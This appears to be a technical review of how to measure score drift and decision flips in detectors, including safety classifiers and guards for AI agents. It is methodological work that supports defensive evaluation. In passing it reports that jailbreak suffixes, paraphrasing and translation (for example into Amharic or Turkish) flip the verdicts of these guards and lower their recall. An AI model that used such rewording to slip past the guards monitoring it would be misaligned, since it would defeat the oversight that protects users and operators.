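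*Dataset-Level Metrics Mask Non-Determinism* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which produce a text by refining it over several steps. Changing settings such as the batch size left benchmark accuracy largely unchanged, but individual predictions flipped, often from one wrong answer to another.

PSI also takes no account of distance, so an input that moves to the next bin counts as much as one that crosses the whole scale. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* (2025) warns that a single sparsely filled bin can dominate the total. For example, a bin whose share falls from 8% to 0.5% contributes 0.21, which alone passes the 0.2 mark. The paper compares PSI with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which cannot exceed ln 2 but is less sensitive to real shifts.

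The rule of thumb also ignores sample size. If two independent samples of n inputs each come from the same source and are sorted into B bins, chance alone produces an average PSI of about 2(B − 1)/n. With ten bins and 100 inputs per sample, that average is 0.18, just below the cut-off for "significant" even though nothing has changed. *An Information-Theoretic Framework for Credit Risk Modeling* derives a standard error for PSI, so an analyst can use a statistical test instead of the fixed cut-offs.

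### Offset, spread and order

Paired scores also show what kind of change took place, which determines whether an operator can correct it. Zhang and Yang describe a judge's score for an input x as

s(x) = g(w·q(x) + b).

Here q(x) is a list of the judge's assessments on separate criteria, w holds the weight of each criterion, b is an offset, and g is an increasing function that turns the total into a reported score. A new version of the judge may change any of them. A change in b moves every total by the same amount. A change in the slope of g stretches the scores or squeezes them together. The same happens if all the weights grow or shrink by the same factor, but any other change in the weights can change the order of some inputs.

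Recalibration means passing all the scores through one fixed function to bring them back into line. It can undo an offset by subtraction, and a stretch or squeeze by division. If the new weights are the old ones multiplied by a positive constant c, the function that converts old scores into new ones is

h(s) = g_new(c·(g_old⁻¹(s) − b_old) + b_new).

The function h recovers the weighted total from the old score, rescales it, and then applies the new offset and the new g. Because h is always increasing, it preserves the order of its inputs, and an operator can invert it. For a detector, moving the threshold to h(t) has the same effect on labels as recalibrating every score.

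Recalibration can't undo a change in the order of inputs. Suppose there are two criteria, and input X has assessments (2, 0) while input Y has (0, 2). With old weights of (1, 1), both score 2. With new weights of (1, 2), X scores 2 and Y scores 4. No function of the old score can produce both new scores, because X and Y have the same old score. Zhang and Yang prove that if the inputs are varied enough, any change in the weights' proportions reverses the order of at least one pair.

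Remapping the scores also cannot undo extreme compression, because any function gives identical scores the same output. The newer Mistral model gave 93% of the pool the same score, even though its written comments were still specific to each proposal.

The model describes a changed judge and fixed inputs, whereas a paraphrase changes the input and leaves the detector alone. What moves then is q(x), not the weights. The resulting drift can still be divided in the same way, by fitting a straight line z′ ≈ a·z + b to the pairs by least squares. The mean squared drift splits exactly into three parts:

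mean(d²) = (mean d)² + (a − 1)²·var(z) + var(e),

where e is what the line fails to explain. The first part is the average shift, the second is the change of spread, and the third includes any reordering.

For Zhang and Yang's Qwen models, fitting a line reduced the standard deviation of the score changes from 1.14 points to 1.06. For Gemma, it fell from 1.33 to 1.29. A change in the spread of scores therefore explained about 14% of the variance in score changes between proposals for Qwen and 6% for Gemma.

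The rest may include reordering, but it also contains curvature, if the true relationship isn't a straight line, and random noise, which was considerable because these judges sampled their answers at random. When Zhang and Yang ran everything again, the changes for each proposal in the two runs correlated at 0.25 for Qwen and 0.81 for Gemma. Most of Qwen's leftover variation was therefore probably noise, while most of Gemma's was a repeatable response to particular proposals.

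The Gemma result mentioned earlier, with weak proposals falling and strong ones rising, is by itself weaker evidence of reordering than Zhang and Yang suggest. They treat it as the clearest sign, but stretching the scores would also push low ones down and high ones up. The poor fit of the line is evidence against a simple stretch, and so is Kendall's τ, which measures agreement in order and is 1 when two rankings match and −1 when one reverses the other. It was 0.51 between the old and new Gemma, compared with 0.70 and 0.82 when each version was paired with a second run of itself.

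Separating out a common offset matters less when scores are compared only with each other. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) tests language models on multiple-choice questions, taking the option with the highest log-likelihood as the model's answer. On one set of science questions, paraphrasing raised the log-likelihood of right answers by 1.50 on average and that of wrong answers by 1.79. Most of the increase was common to both and cancelled out, and accuracy fell by 1.9 points. A common increase does not cancel out in a detector with a fixed threshold, because the threshold does not rise with the scores.

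Recalibration can remove many decision flips, but not necessarily all of them. In Zhang and Yang's study, the newer GPT model was stricter, and its accept-or-reject decisions differed from the older model's for 32.7% of the pool. Recalibrating with an increasing function fitted to the 48 proposals in the test set reduced this to 19.1%.

### The noise floor

Rerunning each Gemma version measured its noise floor, which is the drift that appears when a study changes nothing that should matter. The noise floor was exactly zero for Kasa and colleagues' classifiers, but studies need to measure it separately for any detector that samples its output.

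If repeated runs scatter each logit around its own average with standard deviation σ, this noise tends to cancel in the mean signed drift but accumulates in the mean absolute drift. If the noise is normally distributed, two runs under identical conditions will show an average absolute drift of 2σ/√π, or about 1.13σ.

Subtracting this floor from the mean absolute drift doesn't recover the real drift. If σ is 0.5, the floor is 0.56. If a paraphrase then lowers every logit by 0.5, the mean absolute drift rises to only 0.70, so subtraction leaves 0.14. Subtraction does work for squared drift, provided that the noise is independent of the change. In this example, the mean squared drift rises from 0.50 to 0.75, and the square root of the difference is 0.5, the size of the real drift.

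Noise can also look like a squeeze. Inputs that scored unusually high in the first run tend to score lower in the second, and vice versa, so the fitted slope a is below 1 even if nothing has changed. If the threshold is near the middle of the scores, more than half the inputs will seem to move towards it. The share moving towards the threshold should therefore be compared with the share in a rerun with nothing changed, not with 50%.

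A rerun doesn't control for the other differences a change introduces. Zhang and Yang gave old and new judges a packet of facts about each proposal to see whether shared information would bring their scores together. Packets of irrelevant facts narrowed the difference by 0.11 to 0.17 standard deviations, more than the relevant ones did, although only Qwen's narrowing was statistically significant. Without that control, the small effect of the relevant facts could have been mistaken for an effect of their content. Someone testing a jailbreak suffix could likewise add a harmless suffix of the same length to the same prompts.

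Some of the altered inputs may be faulty. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) used a language model to paraphrase texts for testing monitoring methods, and a manual check found that roughly 14% to 20% of the paraphrases were refusals. A safety classifier is right to give a refusal a low harm score. Removing the 9.4% of paraphrases that a filter identified as refusals had little effect on detection delay, which went from 38.0 steps to 37.8 for one classifier and from 66.6 to 60.8 for Llama Guard. Refusals could distort mean drift more. If 15% of the pairs fall by 8 logits because the paraphraser refused, those pairs contribute −1.2 to the average.

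### The selection trap

Drift should be measured on all inputs, not only on those whose labels flipped. An input can flip only if its score drifts by at least its margin, so looking only at flipped inputs selects for large drift. Suppose that every input is flagged with a margin of 2, and that the drifts are random noise, normally distributed around zero with a standard deviation of 1. Across all inputs, the mean signed drift is zero and the mean absolute drift is 0.80. About 2.3% of the inputs lose their flag, and their mean drift is −2.37. Measuring only those inputs would wrongly suggest that scores had shifted systematically towards "harmless".

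*Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* includes a sample of prompts with adversarial suffixes. In 20 of the 22 prompts it checked manually, the score fell from at least 0.95 to at most 0.01. This is a good way to confirm that the attack corpus contains working attacks. But the average fall across those 20 prompts would be at least 7.5 logits even if the suffixes barely changed the scores of other prompts.

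The same circularity can spoil a test of whether low confidence predicts a detector's mistakes. An attack counts as successful only if it pushes the score across the threshold, and many attacks keep pushing after that. If a researcher tests confidence only on successful attacks, the detector will often look confident in its mistakes because of how the researcher chose the examples, even though its confidence could be low when it makes ordinary errors.

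Measuring drift only on inputs whose label stayed the same has the reverse effect, because it leaves out every drift that crossed the threshold. Kasa and colleagues calculate drift both for all inputs and for this subset, so readers can see how much the restriction matters.

The choice of paraphrase can also introduce selection bias. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* reports increases from the original wording to the best-scoring paraphrase. The highest of several scores will usually be higher than a single score, so some increase would appear even if the paraphrases were no more natural than the originals. Averaging over all paraphrases would avoid this bias.

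Researchers can avoid most of these problems by fixing the set of pairs before looking at the second scores. They can still group inputs by starting margin, since it doesn't depend on the second scores. If the scores are noisy, the margin used for grouping should come from a separate run. Otherwise, inputs that scored high by luck will appear to drift down.

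## How should decision flips be measured?

To count decision flips, a researcher needs each input's label under both conditions, sorted into a two-by-two table. Suppose a detector catches 900 of 1,000 attack prompts. After paraphrasing, it misses 60 of those 900 but catches 50 that it had missed before (invented numbers):

| | Flagged after | Not flagged after | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged before | 840 | 60 | 900 |
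| Not flagged before | 50 | 50 | 100 |
| Total | 890 | 110 | 1,000 |

Recall falls from 90% to 89%, a net change of one point, because there were 60 losses and 50 gains. The gross change, or flip rate, is 11%, because 110 decisions changed. (The 110 in the bottom row counts missed attacks and matches the number of flips by coincidence.)

The two recall figures alone don't determine the flip rate. With the same totals, the detector could have lost 10 attacks and gained none, or lost 110 and gained all 100 that it had missed, so the flip rate could be anywhere from 1% to 21%. *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024) gives a similar example, in which two classifiers with accuracies of 90% and 91% can disagree on 1% to 19% of inputs. In both cases, the upper limit is the sum of the two error rates. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves this limit for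 any two models, since they can disagree only where at least one is wrong.

### Testing the net change

The usual significance test for such a table is McNemar's. With b losses and c gains, its statistic is

(b − c)² / (b + c) = (60 − 50)² / (60 + 50) ≈ 0.91.

The fall in recall is not significant at the 5% level, which requires a test statistic of about 3.84. If every flip were equally likely to be a loss or a gain, the numbers of losses and gains would differ by ten or more over a third of the time.

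Suppose the detector had lost ten attacks and gained none. Recall would fall by the same one point, but McNemar's statistic would be 10, which is clearly significant, even though only 1% of decisions changed. The test measures the imbalance between losses and gains, so a non-significant result doesn't mean the detector is stable. The flip rate needs its own confidence interval, which for 110 flips in 1,000 independent prompts is about 9% to 13%.

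The denominator also matters. The 60 losses are 6.7% of the attacks that the detector caught at first, while the 50 gains are half of those it missed. One paper could report this table as "6.7% of detections lost" and another as "11% of decisions changed."

### Direction and true class

A newly missed attack may let harm through, while a newly flagged harmless request annoys a user or lengthens a reviewer's queue. A study should therefore make one table for attacks and another for harmless inputs, and in each count losses (right to wrong) separately from gains (wrong to right). Researchers who work on model updates call a loss a negative flip. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023) point out in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction* that an update can raise a model's accuracy and still cause errors on inputs that the old version got right, which erodes users'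 trust.

*Language Is a Security Surface for Agent Guards* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) shows how much the direction can matter. The researchers tested guards for AI agents, which are language models that act through software tools. Before each action, the guard reads the user's request and the agent's history, then allows or blocks the action. The researchers reworded or translated only the request, across 1,220 labelled steps from 58 requests.

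On German requests, a guard built on the 30-billion-parameter Nemotron 3.5 changed 6.0% of its verdicts. Its false-positive rate rose by 4.7 points and its recall did not change. On Amharic requests, a guard built on the smaller Nemotron Nano 9B changed only 3.9% of its verdicts, but its recall fell by 7.4 points, which is the more dangerous failure. On Swahili requests, the larger guard changed 6.4% of its verdicts, but both error rates moved by less than a point because the flips nearly cancelled out.

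Pooling attacks and harmless inputs also makes the flip rate depend on the proportion of attacks. If 11% of attacks and 0.4% of harmless inputs flip, a test set that is half attacks has a flip rate of 5.7%. Live traffic with one attack per thousand inputs would have a rate of 0.41%.

Flip rates can also look small because a detector flags very little. If it flags 1% of traffic both before and after a change, at most 2% of decisions can flip. A flip rate of 1% would then mean that half of the flagged inputs lost their flags and an equal number of other inputs gained them.

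### Churn and the flip probability

The flip rate has an older name, prediction churn, in research on retraining and updating models. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* defines churn as the expected disagreement between two models' predictions and credits the definition to a 2016 paper. Some papers also use the word for score drift. *Large scale distributed neural network training through online distillation* (2018) estimates churn from the mean absolute difference between the predictions of two training runs of the same model. It reports a method that reduced this difference by 35%, but we can't infer from this how many labels stopped flipping.

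*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) measures flips across image sequences. It introduced ImageNet-P, a set of images that change step by step, like the frames of a short video. The flip probability is the share of consecutive frame pairs in which the predicted class changes. As *Robustness properties of Facebook's ResNeXt WSL models* (2019) explains, researchers then divide this by the flip probability of AlexNet, an early image classifier, and average over the types of change. The result, called the mean flip rate, is relative to AlexNet, so a value of 50% means half as many flips as AlexNet, not that half of the predictions changed.

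Frames with random noise have no natural order, so the benchmark compares each one with the first frame rather than the previous one, using a formula from *NoisyMix* (2022). The two comparisons can give very different results. Suppose a deepfake detector flags the first three frames of a six-frame clip but not the last three. One of the five consecutive pairs differs (20%), but three of the five later frames differ from the first (60%). If the labels alternated instead, all five consecutive pairs would differ (100%), but the comparison with the first frame would still give 60%.

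### One variant or any of fifteen

Many studies test several variants of each input, which gives two possible flip rates. One is the average share of labels that a single variant changes. The other is the share of inputs for which at least one variant changes the label. If each variant has a chance p of flipping an input, and the k variants are independent, the chance of at least one flip is

1 − (1 − p)^k.

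With an average flip rate of p = 2% per variant and k = 15 variants, 26% of inputs would have at least one flip if flips were independent across variants. Independence is a strong assumption, though. Without it, the same average rate is compatible with anything from 2% of inputs, if the same ones flip under every variant, to 30%, if no input flips under more than one.

The average flip rate is more relevant for an ordinary user, who sends a request in one wording, while the share of requests with at least one flip is more relevant for someone who can keep rewording a request until the detector lets it through. This share can only stay the same or rise as a researcher adds variants, so it means little unless the researcher also reports k, the number of variants per request.

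### When no labels flip

The true flip rate may be above zero even if a study finds no flips. If the true rate is p, the chance of seeing no flips in n independent pairs is (1 − p)^n. Setting this chance to 5% gives an upper 95% confidence bound of p ≈ 3/n, known as the rule of three. For 300 pairs with no flips, the bound is about 1%.

The rule holds only if the pairs are independent. If the 300 pairs came from 20 prompts with 15 paraphrases each, and a prompt's paraphrases tended to flip together, the effective number of pairs would be closer to 20 and the upper limit closer to 15%.

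Flips clustered this way in the agent-guard study. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger translated the requests into Turkish, a guard called TS-Guard changed 9.3% of its verdicts, or about 113 of 1,220. About 21 of these flips, nearly a fifth, came from just one of the 58 requests, which asked for a hotel recommendation in Paris. For that request, the guard went from blocking 12% of the steps to blocking 92%.

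Demirkiran and Ernstberger calculated their confidence intervals by resampling whole agent runs (589 in total). They acknowledge that these intervals are probably too narrow, because many runs shared a request and the requests were what they had changed. Resampling whole requests would have accounted for this.

### Six guards and their paraphrases

In their study of paraphrased chatbot replies, Pinneri and Louizos count any flip in a set of paraphrases. The table gives the percentage of replies with at least one flip for three families of guard model in two sizes each, grouped by original safety score, where a high score means safe:

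| Guard | 0 to 0.25 | Between 0.25 and 0.75 | 0.75 to 1 | Published average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 8B | 50.0 | 83.3 | 0.25 | 44.5 |
| Llama Guard 3, 1B | 75.0 | 76.9 | 0.80 | 50.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 8B | 60.0 | 23.6 | 0.06 | 27.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.1, 2B | 35.7 | 48.6 | 0.77 | 28.4 |
| ShieldGemma, 9B | 38.9 | 50.0 | 0.58 | 29.8 |
| ShieldGemma, 2B | 53.1 | 51.4 | 0.49 | 35.0 |

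The published average is the mean of the other three columns, so each group of replies counts equally, even though the groups may differ greatly in size. A rate of 0.06% requires at least 1,500 or so replies, while a rate of 60% could come from three flips in five replies. If most replies were in the safe group, the share of all replies that flipped would be far below 27.9%. Small groups also give very uncertain rates. If the 75% for the smaller Llama Guard came from three flips in four replies, its 95% confidence interval would run from 19% to 99%.

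Some flips may also be correct, because the paraphrase changed the text's meaning. Pinneri and Louizos used a language model to check that each paraphrase kept its meaning, and they tested this checker on a public set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. Only 64% of the pairs it accepted met the study's similarity standard. Accepting only its most confident answers raised this to 92%, but the checker then found fewer than 7% of the truly equivalent pairs. The share meeting the standard might be higher for real paraphrases than for this mixed set. Counting a whole set as flipped if any paraphrase in it flips makes the problem worse, since one faulty paraphrase is enough.

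One published example shows how hard it can be to judge whether two sentences mean the same thing. Llama Guard scored "Don't let anyone in." at 0.21 and "Prevent any unauthorized access." at 0.90. The paper treats these as equivalent, but the second sentence would allow authorised people in.

### Fewer flips, but a worse detector

Pinneri and Louizos also trained the guards to score paraphrases more consistently. They fine-tuned each guard to move the scores of all paraphrases in a set toward a shared target. The simplest target was the set's mean score. Among replies with middling scores, the mean target left the three larger guards with an average flip rate of 13.8%, compared with 28.7% for the method the paper recommends. For the three smaller guards, the rates were 3.2% with the mean target and 31.7% with the recommended method.

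A low flip rate doesn't show that a guard is accurate, since a guard that calls everything safe never flips. Training on the mean gave the lowest flip rates, but it pushed scores towards "safe", and accuracy on a separate benchmark fell by an average of 0.7% of its original value for the larger guards and 1.3% for the smaller ones. The recommended method chooses its target based on how the scores in a set are skewed. For example, if a few paraphrases score much safer than the rest, it uses a low percentile so that those few don't pull the target up. With this method, accuracy rose by 2.8% and 2.4% of its original value, or about 1.8 and 1.4 percentage points.

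Some guards trained on the mean had no replies left in the confidently unsafe group, so the paper gives no flip rate for that group. This suggests that the replies were regrouped by their new scores after training. If so, the flip rates before and after training cover different sets of replies, even where they share a heading.

Temperature scaling shows how misleading that can be. It can't remove any flips at a threshold of 0.5, yet the paper reports that it reduced ShieldGemma's flip rate in the middle group from 50% to 3%. The fitted temperature was 5, which moves every reply with an original score between about 0.004 and 0.996 into that group. Most of the added replies presumably had stable labels, which would lower the group's flip rate. Grouping replies by their original scores and keeping those groups fixed would avoid this.

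### Subtracting a placebo

Some decisions would flip even without rewording. Demirkiran and Ernstberger estimated this noise floor with a placebo version of each request that differed from the original only in spacing. They subtracted each guard's placebo flip rate from its flip rate under rewording to get the placebo-adjusted flip rate. The placebo rates ranged from zero to 12.7%, so an unadjusted flip rate of 5% could be a strong effect for one guard and less than the noise for another.

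For English rewording, they used typing errors, a language model's rewrites in four styles, and one human paraphrase. Averaged over these six, the adjusted flip rate was at most 1.4 points for the general-purpose models they used as guards. For the four guards built for agents, it was 1.3 points for Safiron, 1.4 for TS-Guard, 1.8 for AgentDoG and 3.5 for ShieldAgent. Translation had a larger effect, up to 10.5 points for ShieldAgent on Swahili.

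Subtracting the noise floor from the observed flip rate only approximately isolates the effect of rewording. If rewording alone would reverse a share e of decisions and noise independently reverses a share f, the observed flip rate is e + f − 2ef, because a decision reversed by both ends up unchanged. Subtracting f leaves e(1 − 2f), which is about three-quarters of e when the noise floor f is 12.7%.

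The error can be larger when noise and rewording affect the same inputs. If the guard flags an input at random half the time, two runs on it will disagree half the time. If it flags a paraphrase of that input every time, the original and paraphrased runs will also disagree half the time. The adjusted flip rate would then be zero, even though the paraphrase raised the flagging rate from 50% to 100%.

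The noisiest guard in the study, gpt-oss-120b, may be a case of this. Its adjusted flip rate under English rewording was only 0.6 points, but in all six versions its false-positive rate was 3.2 to 5.6 points lower than with the original requests. Such similar shifts might also come from something that changed between runs rather than from the wording. Comparing the error rates under rewording with those under the placebo would help tell these explanations apart, so the placebo is useful for net changes as well as flips.

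A placebo flip rate can itself be a sign of fragility. TS-Guard ran once per request with no random sampling, yet changes in spacing alone reversed 4.5% of its verdicts. An operator would want to know both that rate and the adjusted one.

A flip rate of zero also needs interpretation. A guard built on Gemini 3.8 Flash changed at most one of 3,660 verdicts in any condition. But it also gave the same verdict on every original request as a version that wasn't given the request, so rewording the request could hardly have mattered. Its accuracy was still the highest in the study, but its low flip rate doesn't show that it would be stable on a task where it had to use the request.

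### Why the two studies differ so much

Pinneri and Louizos report flip rates of 24% to 83% for replies with middling scores. In the agent-guard study, English rewording added at most 3.5 points for any guard. Three differences between the studies could explain much of this contrast, though neither study isolates their effects.

The first is the metric. Before the floor was subtracted, TS-Guard changed an average of 5.9% of its verdicts across the six English versions. If those flips were independent, about 31% of steps would have flipped at least once, and with 15 such versions about 60% would. The same guard could therefore have a flip rate of 1.4% or 60%, depending on whether the researcher subtracts the floor and whether a flip in any one version is enough to count a step as flipped. Flips in that study were clustered, so the true any-flip figure would probably be lower. Pinneri and Louizos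 also separate out the replies closest to the threshold, while the agent-guard figures cover all steps.

The task also matters. Pinneri and Louizos reworded the reply the guard was judging, while Demirkiran and Ernstberger reworded a request and kept the action the guard was judging the same. In about 60% of steps, the agent's history also repeated most of the request's original content, so the guard could still read much of it there.

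The remaining difference is the noise floor, which Pinneri and Louizos did not subtract. Their figures may therefore include flips that a change in spacing would also have caused. Noise is unlikely to explain rates as high as 83%, but it accumulates when an input counts as flipped if any of its variants flips. At a floor of 4.5% per variant, noise alone would flip half of the inputs at least once over 15 independent variants.

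The kinds of guard and rewording also differed. When Pinneri and Louizos kept the same six guards and metric but used styles such as legalese and pirate talk, the flip rate for confidently safe replies rose from below 1% to between 6% and 49%.

The 1.4-point figure also depends on the threshold. Most guards in the agent study gave a score of 0, 0.5 or 1, and in the main results, a score of 0.5 or above counts as a block. When only a score of 1 counted, the largest adjusted rate among the general-purpose models rose to 2.7 points.

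### Changing the model instead of the input

The same table works when an operator replaces the detector and keeps the inputs. Kim (2026), in *Lottery Tickets Are Not Deployment Tickets*, removed at least half of the weights from image classifiers. In the main version, Kim then reset the remaining weights to their starting values and retrained them. For each original network, Kim set a confidence threshold that sent about 10% of images to human review, then applied the same threshold to the smaller network.

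When the smaller network's accuracy was within 3 points of the original's, roughly 7% to 10% of the decisions to accept or review an image changed. On one set of small photographs, accuracy fell from 94.53% to 94.39%, but 8.5% of these decisions changed, while the predicted class changed for only 4.8% of images. In another test, the smaller network was slightly more accurate, and 9.7% of the decisions still changed.

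If two networks each picked 10% of images for review independently at random, they would differ on 18% of decisions. The flip rate of 8.5% is nearly half of that. At that flip rate, if the review rate had stayed at exactly 10%, over 40% of the images originally sent to review would now have skipped it. Kim splits the flips by direction, as the paired table does. The rates in the two directions add up to the flip rate, and the difference between them is the change in the review rate.

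Removing weights may not have caused all of these flips. *Locally Adaptive Label Smoothing for Predictive Churn* (2021) describes how two training runs of the same model often disagree on individual inputs even when their accuracies are similar. Kim had no independently retrained full-size network to measure this baseline disagreement, and says that attributing the changes to the missing weights would require one.

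Some of his other results suggest that the floor could be high. In one experiment with 80% of the weights removed, a network retrained from its original values changed 8.5% of decisions, while two that continued from the trained weights changed only 3.7% and 3.2%. The pattern didn't hold on a different set of images, where a network that continued from trained weights changed 11.7% of decisions, compared with 9.7% for the main method.

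An extra training run can also help identify inputs whose decisions might flip. *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning* (2026) trains a second model on a resampled version of the training data and ranks inputs by the difference between the two models' predictions. On eight chemistry datasets, this ranking was better than a single model's uncertainty at predicting which labels would flip after retraining.

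## Can score drift predict how many decisions will flip?

Drift alone can't, because the flip rate also depends on how many inputs start close to the threshold. Suppose a change lowers every logit by exactly 1. Two detectors have normally distributed margins with a standard deviation of 1, but the first detector's margins average 4 and the second's average 1 (invented numbers). An input flips if its margin was at least 0 but below 1. The share of inputs in that range is

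- Φ(−3) − Φ(−4) ≈ 0.13% for the first detector, and
- Φ(0) − Φ(−1) ≈ 34.1% for the second,

where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal. The mean, median and upper quantiles of the logit drift are the same for both detectors, yet the second has about 260 times as many flips.

Measuring drift in probabilities helps only a little. With a threshold of 0.5, the average probability falls by about 0.04 for the first detector and 0.20 for the second, a fivefold difference.

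### Flip rates at every threshold

Drift and flips have an exact relationship, but it covers all possible thresholds at once. Let s be an input's original score and s′ its new score. For a threshold t, let U(t) be the share of inputs that cross it upwards (s < t ≤ s′) and D(t) the share that cross it downwards (s′ < t ≤ s). The flip rate at t is U(t) + D(t).

An input whose score rises from 0.10 to 0.30 counts towards U at every threshold between those two values. That stretch of thresholds is 0.20 long, which is also the size of the input's drift. The same holds for falling scores and D. Averaging over all inputs gives two identities:

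- ∫ [U(t) − D(t)] dt = mean signed drift
- ∫ [U(t) + D(t)] dt = mean absolute drift

*Adversarial Cues in Decision Models Used as Judges* (Liu, 2026) gives the first of these. The second follows from the same argument if downward crossings count as positive.

Mean absolute drift equals the area under the curve of flip rate against threshold. When scores run from 0 to 1, the thresholds span a length of 1, so this area is also the flip rate averaged over all thresholds.

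Four invented pairs show how this works: 0.95 → 0.70, 0.90 → 0.60, 0.55 → 0.45 and 0.10 → 0.30.

| Threshold above | Up to | Crossing upwards | Crossing downwards | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.10 | 0.30 | 25% | 0% | 25% |
| 0.30 | 0.45 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.45 | 0.55 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.55 | 0.60 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.60 | 0.70 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.70 | 0.90 | 0% | 50% | 50% |
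| 0.90 | 0.95 | 0% | 25% | 25% |
| 0.95 | 1 | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Multiplying each flip rate by the length of its threshold range and adding the results gives 0.2125, which is also the mean of the four absolute drifts (0.25, 0.30, 0.10 and 0.20). The area under the upward curve is 0.05 and the area under the downward curve is 0.1625. Subtracting the second from the first gives the mean signed drift, −0.1125. The mean absolute drift is not enough to work out the flip rate at a particular threshold, which is 25% at 0.5, 50% at 0.8 and zero at 0.4.

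An operator who knows the threshold will lie between a and b can calculate the average flip rate over just that range. The operator replaces every score below a with a and every score above b with b, then divides the mean absolute drift of the adjusted scores by b − a. For thresholds between 0.7 and 0.9, the first two pairs both become 0.9 → 0.7 and the other two show no drift, so the average flip rate is 50%. This also works for logits, which have no finite overall range to average over.

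If the threshold is 0.5, a mean absolute drift above 0.5 guarantees some flips. An input's score can move by at most 0.5 if its label stays the same, and by at most 1 if its label flips. If F is the flip rate, the mean absolute drift is at most 0.5(1 − F) + F, so F is at least twice the mean absolute drift minus 1. A mean absolute drift of 0.6 means that at least 20% of labels flipped, but one below 0.5 doesn't guarantee any flips. Drift sets no upper limit on the flip rate, because even a tiny drift could flip every label if all the scores started right beside the threshold.

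In Liu's experiments, two models judged whether the final value in an answer matched a reference value. All the answers ended in a wrong value, and a small punctuation edit left that value unchanged. After the edit, one model, Jev, raised its score for "correct" on 69 of 80 questions and kept it the same on the other 11. The mean rise was 0.1455, so a threshold chosen at random between 0 and 1 would have flipped 14.6% of labels on average. Jev's own verdict flipped on 10 of the 80 questions, or 12.5%.

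The other model, from Liquid AI, had a mean absolute drift of 0.032 on 79 complete pairs. That implies an average flip rate of 3.2%, but only one verdict flipped (1.3%). The comparison is approximate for both models because they chose among three options rather than applying a threshold to one score. Some of Jev's drift was noise, since repeating identical requests moved its scores by an average of 0.011 without the edit and 0.035 with it.

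The signed identity also applies to differences between conditions. In a later experiment with 200 new questions, the edit raised the number of wrong answers Jev accepted from 2 to 52 when the request's fields were in one order, but had no effect on acceptance when they were in another. The edit's effect was therefore 25 percentage points larger in the first order. Its effect on the mean score was 0.20 larger, which corresponds to 20 points at an average threshold. With a second set of grading instructions, the differences were 23.5 points and 0.17. In this experiment, estimating the extra acceptances from average drift would have given roughly the right number, but somewhat too few.

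### When flips match total variation

A common rule of thumb is that the flip rate roughly equals the mean total variation. Khan and Tiwari cite a study by Almeida Felicio that compared each of 19 language models with a compressed version and found that the two measures were close.

With two classes, total variation is the absolute change in one probability, so its mean is the flip rate averaged over all thresholds. The rule therefore works for a two-class detector only if the threshold in use has a roughly average flip rate. For small drifts, we can be more specific:

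flip rate at t ≈ g(t) · A(t).

Here g(t) is the density of the original scores at the threshold t, and A(t) is the mean absolute drift of the inputs that start near t. An input whose score drifts by a toward the threshold can cross it only if the score starts within a of it. When a is small, the share of inputs that start within a of the threshold on one side is about g(t) · a.

If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the density of scores at the threshold, g(t), is 1. If inputs near the threshold also drift as much as the rest, the flip rate equals the mean total variation. The flip rate is higher than the mean total variation when scores cluster around the threshold, and lower when they cluster near 0 and 1.

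The approximation is accurate only for small drifts. For the detector with an average margin of 1, if every logit drops by 0.1, the predicted flip rate is 2.4% and the true rate is 2.5%. If every logit drops by 1, the predicted rate is 24.2% but the true rate is 34.1%, because the formula uses the density at the threshold, and the density rises across the wider strip.

Khan and Tiwari tested the rule on Laya, the 421-million-parameter model from which they deleted layers. For each of many kinds of compression, they divided the flip rate by the mean total variation. On questions like those in Laya's training data, the median ratio was 0.81, and it was 0.92 when they counted only compression that rounded the weights. They had predicted a ratio below 0.6 on 800 questions from four public benchmarks, but the median was 1.75.

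One kind of 4-bit rounding changed 21.4% of decisions on the benchmark questions and 4.3% on the familiar ones. A plausible explanation is that the benchmark questions had smaller starting margins. The gap between the log-probabilities of the two leading options was 0.7 for a typical benchmark question and 5.7 for a typical familiar one. It was below 1 for 59% of the benchmark questions and 4% of the familiar ones.

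Laya also did poorly on the benchmarks, answering only 36.8% of the questions correctly, when guessing among four options would have got 25% right. The ratio of 1.75 may therefore be higher than is usual for a model doing the work it was trained for.

Even on the synthetic questions made for the study, the ratio depended heavily on the kind of compression:

| Change to Laya | Mean total variation | Decisions changed | Ratio |
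|---|---|---|---|
| 4-bit weights, one scale per group of 32 inputs | 6.2% | 5.5% | 0.89 |
| 4-bit weights, one scale per output channel | 12.1% | 9.6% | 0.80 |
| Last 4 layers deleted | 10.3% | 0.4% | 0.04 |
| Last 10 layers deleted | 66.8% | 5.1% | 0.08 |
| First layer deleted | 65.8% | 70.3% | 1.07 |

Deleting Laya's last ten layers moved its probabilities by almost the same amount, measured by total variation, as deleting its first layer, but deleting the first layer changed about 14 times as many decisions. Without the last ten layers, Laya's average confidence in its chosen option fell from 92.3% to 26.1%, but the same option usually remained the most probable. Using total variation to estimate flips would therefore have greatly overestimated them for that version.

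Using margins improved the predictions. Khan and Tiwari fitted a straight line from the original margins to the compressed model's margins, then used it to predict the flip rate on held-out questions. The prediction was off by at most 1.1 percentage points for rounded weights, but by up to 9.0 points for deleted layers and other ways of removing weights. This approach still requires scoring some inputs under both conditions, and it works only where the new margins follow the old ones closely.

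### Confidence as a predictor of flips

Predicting which decisions will flip is easier than predicting how many. For one kind of 4-bit rounding, Laya's original margin separated decisions that flipped from those that didn't with an AUROC of 0.91. Across six kinds of compression, an average of 23.4% of decisions flipped in the fifth of questions where Laya had been least confident, compared with 2.62% in the fifth where it had been most confident.

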